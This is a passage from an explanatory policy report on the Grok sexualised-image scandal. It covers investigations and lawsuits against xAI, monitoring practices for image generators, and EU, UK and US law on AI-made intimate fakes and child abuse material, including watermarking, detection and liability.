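| Ofcom, the British media regulator | 12 January | Narrowed to illegal content on X in October; no finding yet |
| California's attorney general | 14 January | Investigating whether xAI broke state law |
| European Commission | 26 January | Still pending in December |
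| Britain's Information Commissioner | 3 February | Examining how xAI developed and released Grok, and its use of personal data |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | February | Examining compliance with EU privacy law |
| Paris prosecutors | Before 2026, later widened to deepfakes | Searched X's offices in February; Musk did not attend an April hearing |
| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | – | Found in June that Grok had violated privacy law |

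Irish police had a further 244 investigations into Grok pictures by early March, about half of them related to child abuse material.

Ofcom's case shows why these investigations can miss the worst material. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that British law let it investigate X, where people shared illegal pictures, but not pictures that the standalone Grok service made for a single user. By October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it had found that some accounts with no proof of age could reach pornography on X. X had fixed this problem, which was not directly related to the Grok reports that led to the case. Ofcom then paused the child-protection part of the case to move faster on illegal content.

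The European case depends partly on what X knew in advance. Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports X produced under EU rules and found that none of them assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X or closely tied to it. That seems right on safety grounds, whatever the Commission decides about the law, because the editing button was on X and the pictures appeared there.

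### Lawsuits over who is responsible

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI on 15 January over sexualised pictures of her, including one made from a photo taken when she was 14. xAI countersued, alleging that she had broken its terms of service. In March, three Tennessee teenagers sued over abuse images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them, and the city of Baltimore also sued.

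Jess Asato, a British MP who had criticised Grok, sued xAI in June. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she wants a court to require "effective and permanent technical measures" against manipulated pictures of her. *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that the case was still under way in late October. xAI would need to run face recognition on every upload to carry out such an order for one person. A rule against sexualising anyone in an uploaded photo would protect her without face recognition, and would also protect people who can't afford to sue.

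xAI has taken the position that the users are to blame. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child abuse material, its first case against a user, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports. If the allegation is true, the man deserves to face the consequences, but so many people made sexualised pictures that suing them one at a time could reach only a tiny share.

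Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia says xAI left out safeguards that were standard in the industry and then misled people about the January fixes. It is asking for $2,500 per wilful violation, so the total would depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. xAI replied that it had "acted promptly" when "bad actors" misused Grok, and that it suspends accounts and informs the police. Its claim to have acted promptly is hard to accept given the reports from May 2025. But Virginia's comparison with the rest of the industry makes Grok's competitors look somewhat better than they are, because Wired found that people had also used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make non-consensual sexualised pictures.

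SpaceX, which now owns the company behind Grok, estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock-market listing documents, according to Clubic.

### Guarding a service that is already running

xAI could have noticed the problem with very little effort. At the rates in the January counts, a random sample of just 100 of Grok's pictures would have contained 40 or more sexualised ones. Rarer harms need a larger sample. If 0.5% of pictures sexualise someone who appears to be a child, a daily sample of 1,000 has about a 99% chance of containing at least one.

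A classifier can sort the sample first so that staff see less of it, and the company needs a legal procedure for anything that may be abuse material. The company should draw a separate sample from each place where people can use the generator, because the pictures on X were milder than those on Grok's website. Sudden growth is also a reason to check what people are making. On 6 January X's head of product celebrated record engagement on the network, but a fourteenfold rise in pictures should have prompted a check.

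Reports from victims catch problems that sampling can't, above all missing consent. The person in the picture may not have an account, so the reporting form has to work without one. Staff should remove the picture and its copies, which perceptual hashes can find, and add the request that produced it to the company's tests. Bouchaud found that most of the content was still online on 2 January, after the Grok account had acknowledged abuse. As Indicator points out, victims still have to search for pictures of themselves even when removal is fast, so removal can't replace checks before publication.

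Outside researchers can also help, if the company lets them. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into non-consensual sexual images on the site, a problem he says goes well beyond Grok. The outside counts in January relied on public pictures, and nobody could do the same for Grok's private app.

The company also needs to be able to switch off one feature everywhere at once, and to decide beforehand what will trigger this. By 2 January the abuse was international news and the Grok account had posted an admission of lapses. If xAI had turned off edits of people that night, it would have prevented six days of sexualised pictures. At the average daily rates, that is 1.2 million pictures by the Times' estimate and 1.6 million by the centre's. Users would have gone a week or two without a feature that had been available for nine days.

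Before a company switches a feature back on, testers should repeat the full safety test and add the requests that caused the trouble, along with close variations such as the requests for leotards that got past X's block. They should test free and paid accounts on every app and website that uses the model. They should also run the same test before a launch. Ofcom is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The model could already undress people in photos in May, but the button added in December let anyone do it to any photo on the network with one click. A safety test from before that change would have been out of date even if Grok had passed it.

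## What the law requires of makers, platforms and users

Most laws on abusive AI content punish the person who makes or shares it, or require websites to take it down. On 2 December 2026, the European Union began requiring makers of generators to guard them against producing child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of people who did not consent. British and American law still deals mainly with individual offenders, tools built to make such content, and the sites where it spreads.

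### Making an image or a tool

In England and Wales, realistic fake photographs of child abuse have been illegal since 1994, so the law already covered those made with AI. Creating a fake nude of an adult without their consent, or asking someone else to create one, became an offence only in February 2026, when a provision of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Prosecutors don't have to show that the maker meant to share the picture.

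The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to create CSAM. This could cover an add-on trained on abuse images, but probably not a general-purpose generator with weak filters, because it wasn't made for abuse. In January 2026 ministers said they would use the same bill to outlaw supplying tools designed to make fake nudes of adults.

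US federal law bans computer-made sexual images of children that look like real photographs or show an identifiable child. State laws vary. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI notes that many state laws on child sexual abuse material predate synthetic media, and asks legislatures to say explicitly that AI-made material counts. It also asks them to encourage safety work by "responsible providers", presumably including itself.

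Federal law punishes publishing a fake nude of an adult but not making one. Many state laws work the same way. In 2025, for example, Maryland extended its law against distributing intimate images without consent, which carries up to two years in prison, to cover AI deepfakes, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *FTC sends warning letters to 12 nudify AI websites* (2026). Since January 2026, people in California who are shown in deepfake pornography can also sue companies that knowingly help keep a deepfake pornography service running.

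### The EU's ban

The new EU rule applies to the generator itself. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the EU's AI Act, shows the exact wording. A company may not release a system that is meant to produce CSAM or realistic intimate images without consent. It also may not release a general-purpose system if all of the following are true:

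- such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"
- people can get them without significant technical changes to the system
- the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that it sees or hears about

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, lists safeguards that could qualify, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood.

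The regulation sets no acceptable failure rate, and "reproducible" could mean several things. If a generator fails on 0.5% of hostile attempts, someone who makes about 600 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture. A regulator could consider that failure reproducible, or consider the filter very good. Testing whether plainly worded requests produce forbidden pictures most of the time would be a sensible start, since no maker could claim that such an outcome was unforeseeable.

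The ban on intimate images covers only pictures that expose certain parts of the body or show sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people, so it probably wouldn't have applied to many of the bikini pictures that Grok made. The British offence is broader because it includes pictures of people covered only by underwear, although it's less clear whether a bikini counts.

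The ban also leaves out most individual users. The AI Act's rules on use apply to "deployers", a term it defines to exclude anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate therefore falls under national criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making such a picture and then sharing it publicly, but lets each country decide whether making one is a crime by itself.

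Open-weight models get no general exemption, so the ban's effect on them depends largely on what counts as a significant technical change. Deleting an image checker takes so little skill that it would be odd to call it significant. Using 20 photos to train an add-on is harder to classify. If regulators treat it as minor, publishers of open models will need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which nobody knows how to guarantee. If they treat it as significant, the ban will do little about the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

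Companies may still offer a generator for intimate images if it reliably collects proof of consent. In Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, the researcher Silvia Semenzin argues that whoever creates or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove they never gave it. She is right, and a ticked box doesn't prove consent, though it was the only safeguard on the nudify sites that Shultz and Mantzarlis audited.

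The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million. An anonymous operator outside the EU has much less reason to fear a fine, and nine of the ten audited sites were still reachable from EU countries just after the ban began.

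### Sharing and removal

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that carry users' content have also had to remove such an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. The Act leaves similar state laws in place, as the National Law Review notes, so a platform may have to follow several procedures.

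A picture can spread widely online before the 48-hour deadline passes. One fake picture of Taylor Swift stayed on X for 17 hours, which is well within the limit. The rule will help most with pictures that spread slowly or that a site would otherwise ignore for weeks.

The FTC enforces the removal rule. It wrote to major platforms before the rule took effect and opened a complaints website (FTC, 2026) on the day it did. It then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools because they appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. According to the letter's template, this is not a formal finding that anyone broke the law.

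These letters show that a removal law is an awkward way to stop a generator. A nudify site could add a working complaints form, comply with that part of the Act and keep making fake nude images of people. Many victims could not use the form anyway, because the site shows each picture only to the user who made it. The letters may still deter some operators, but a law against supplying the tool would be more direct.

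In England and Wales, sharing a fake intimate image without consent has been an offence since January 2024. Platforms have separate duties, which Ofcom enforces. On 9 September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned companies that within weeks they would need protections against the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes. The year before, it had proposed measures including hash matching, which can block a known picture at upload, before the victim has to find it and complain. In February 2026 the government announced plans for a 48-hour removal rule like the American one.

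### Marking files as AI-made

The AI Act also requires makers to mark AI-generated pictures, video, sound and text in a form that software can read. Systems released since 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start, and older ones had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover. The later deadline did not delay the separate duty to disclose deepfakes, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. That duty falls on deployers, so it doesn't apply to people posting fakes for private amusement.

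C2PA, the industry standard that OpenAI uses, attaches a signed record to the file. The generator writes down what made the picture and when, computes a cryptographic hash of the picture, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. In a toy version of one common scheme, the hash is 2 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The company uses its secret number, 7, to compute the signature:

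2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33

A viewer's software then raises the signature to the public power:

29³ = 24,389, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33

The result matches the hash, so the record is genuine. If someone had changed the picture, its hash would no longer be 2 and the check would fail. Real keys are so large that nobody can feasibly work out the secret number from the public one.

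The signature makes changes to the record detectable, but it doesn't keep the record attached to the file. A screenshot doesn't include the record, and many sites remove it when users upload a file. The signature also proves only who signed the record, so a dishonest signer can sign a false one.

A hidden watermark such as SynthID is in the picture itself, so it survives a screenshot. The simplest kind uses a secret random pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel:

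marked pixel = original pixel + s × pattern

With s = 1, each pixel changes by one brightness level out of 256, a change nobody can see. To find the mark, a detector multiplies every pixel by its entry in the pattern and averages the results. The picture's content mostly cancels out because it is unrelated to the pattern, while the mark averages to s. If brightness varies by about 50 levels across a million pixels, the typical random error is 50 / √1,000,000 = 0.05. The mark's value of 1 is 20 times that, so the detector will almost never miss it.

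But if editing destroys 95% of the pattern, only 0.05 is left, and the detector can't distinguish it from chance. Cropping or rotating also misaligns the pixels and the pattern. SynthID uses neural networks to add and find its mark, which makes the mark tougher than this simple version, but heavy editing or redrawing the picture with another generator can still remove it.

The FTC recommends hashing to keep removed images from coming back. Shared hash lists can also help people who fear that an intimate image will spread. Adults can use StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, to compute a hash on their own phone and send only the hash to participating platforms. NCMEC runs a similar service for people who were under 18 in the picture.

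| Method | What it can show | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record (C2PA) | Who signed the file and what they recorded about it | Screenshots, uploads that strip the data, a dishonest signer |
| Hidden watermark (SynthID) | That a particular company's generator made the file | Heavy editing, redrawing with another generator |
| Shared hash list | That the file matches one already reported | Newly generated pictures, large changes, sites that don't take part |

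Neither kind of mark helps if the generator never adds it, and most generators that people run at home don't. When a mark is present, investigators can use it to find out which company to ask for account records, and this may be its main use against abuse.

A label does little for the person in a fake nude. It could have helped Stella, whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed, prove that the pictures weren't of her. But classmates who share a labelled fake are still sharing a sexual picture of someone who never agreed to it, and the humiliation doesn't depend on anyone believing the picture is real. Labels are more useful for fabricated news events, where the harm comes mostly from the deception.

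### Reporting child abuse material

US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it, and to preserve what they reported for a year. It doesn't require them to look for it, so a company that never checks has nothing to report. Congress left out a search requirement because courts might treat companies that were forced to search as agents of the government, and evidence they found without a warrant could become unusable at trial.

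In Europe, privacy law has restricted even voluntary searches of private messages. A temporary exemption expired on 3 April 2026 because lawmakers could not agree on an extension. Its replacement, the European Union's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), dated 22 July, would require companies that scan messages to report how many false positives their tools produce. This requirement is useful because a published error rate for Amazon's tool would have made its million mistaken reports easier to foresee.

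OpenAI's detection tool, released on 16 November 2026 and described in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, makes it cheaper to look for new child sexual abuse material. Newsroom America reports that approved organisations can use the classifier for free, and that OpenAI calls it the first widely available one with a separate signal for AI-made images. That signal could help analysts decide which images may show a child who needs rescuing now, but they should not rely on it alone because AI-made images can also show real victims.

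The tool makes about as many finds as its predecessor from 48% fewer flags, so each flag is about 1 / 0.52 = 1.9 times as likely to be right. In an early test by fal, a company that hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the most confident flags as previously unknown abuse images. This is a good rate for such a rare category, but more than a quarter of those flags were something else, so a person has to check each one before the company reports anyone. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, explains that applicants need a way to review flags and report to NCMEC. ROOST's program Coop provides both.

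Rodriguez and colleagues point out that published error rates help organisations decide where to set their thresholds and when to bring in human reviewers. This is urgent because the tool has a lower detection rate for Black children, so a company that relied on it alone would protect them less. Adding hash matching and a second classifier trained on different data might narrow the gap.

OpenAI also added warnings to ChatGPT for people who try to find abuse material. The service removes the conversation, points the person towards help and pauses the account for 24 hours. If the person keeps trying, OpenAI can close the account or report them to the authorities. This seems a reasonable response to someone who hasn't yet obtained anything, but it doesn't replace reporting a user who uploads an abuse image.

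### Which laws act before the picture exists

| Law | Who must act | Does it require guardrails in a general-purpose generator? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on intimate fakes and CSAM | Makers, and professional users | Yes, for this content only |
| EU marking duty | Makers | No, only a mark on the result |
| British offence of creating intimate fakes | The person who makes or requests one | No |
| British offence covering CSAM tools | Anyone who makes, holds or supplies one | No, only tools made or adapted for abuse |
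| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish, and platforms after a request | No |
| US reporting duty | Services that know of the material | No |

Criminal laws can deter people before they make anything, but police can't act on a fake nude until it exists. Of the laws in the table, only the EU ban holds makers of general-purpose generators responsible for preventing such images. The ban doesn't cover gore, hate material, fabricated news events or ordinary speech in a voice cloned without permission.

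In Britain, Ofcom's powers turned out not to cover the standalone Grok service. The government said in February 2026 that it would bring all AI chatbots under the duties on illegal content. Tennessee has had a narrower rule for voices since 2024, which makes companies liable for knowingly supplying tools whose main purpose is to imitate particular people without permission. A general voice-cloning service could argue that its main purpose is something else.

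### Free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule because it makes censorship easy. Anyone can send a request, and the Act sets no specific penalty for a false one. It also protects platforms from lawsuits when they remove lawful content in good faith. Platforms have 48 hours to comply and may be fined if they don't, so their safest choice is to remove everything reported. Supporters answer that the rule covers only a narrow type of image, and that a wrongful removal can be reversed, unlike a leak. The supporters have the better argument for intimate images, but a penalty for knowingly false requests would answer much of the criticism with little burden on victims.

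EU lawmakers similarly defend their ban by pointing out that it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, exempts anything done with consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards. But regulators can fine a maker 7% of its turnover for letting too much through and can't fine it for refusing too much, so some makers will probably block anatomy lessons and life drawing. The Commission could reduce the incentive to block too much by stating in its guidelines that regulators will consider a safeguard's rate of wrongful refusals when deciding whether it is reasonable.

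American courts give speech more protection. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-made sexual images of children that involved no real child. Prosecutors have since relied partly on obscenity law, but in February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-made images at home. The judge let charges of producing and distributing them go ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal. Those who favour a complete ban argue that generators can learn from real victims' pictures and that investigators can no longer tell which images show a real child. The Supreme Court rejected an early version of the second argument in 2002, when convincing fakes were much harder to make. The first argument was not available then, because generators that learn from victims' pictures did not yet exist.

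Political fakes are harder still to regulate. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms and the other because it violated the First Amendment. Rules on intimate images are more likely to survive in court because they protect a particular person's privacy and don't require officials to decide which political claims are deceptive.

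### Platform immunity and liability for design

Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. It doesn't protect anyone who helped create the content. Companies can argue that a generator is only a tool, because the user supplies the photo and the instruction. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it doesn't cover what generative AI produces.

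Wyden and Cox's reading fits fake nudes well. Courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In a nudify edit, the user supplies a lawful photo of a clothed person, and the generator adds the nude body that makes the image unlawful. X would have a stronger claim to immunity for fakes that users made elsewhere and uploaded. Section 230 also doesn't block federal criminal prosecution.

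Even without immunity, a victim has to show that the maker did something wrong. One traditional test for negligence in US law, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, is whether

B < P × L

B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a check that compares edited photos with the originals would cost a company $2 million a year, including the cost of wrongly refused requests. If the check would prevent 10,000 abusive pictures a year and a court valued the average harm at $1,000, it would prevent $10 million of harm, and leaving it out would be negligent. Humiliation is hard to value in dollars, but in this example leaving out the check would be negligent at any average harm above $200.

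Makers argue that they shouldn't be liable because the user is the wrongdoer, no filter is perfect, and the threat of lawsuits would push them to refuse too many requests. Small developers and publishers of open-weight models also can't control what people do with a model after downloading it. These are good reasons not to hold makers liable for every harmful image. They are much weaker when a hosted generator makes fake nudes of real people in response to plainly worded requests and its owner has known about it for months, as Virginia and Oregon allege in their suits over Grok.

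US courts have only begun to decide whether AI companies are liable for what their products generate. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question. In the EU, a revised directive on defective products will cover software released after 9 December 2026. It allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm, so the target of a fake nude might be able to sue the generator's maker without proving negligence. She would still have to show that the generator was defective.
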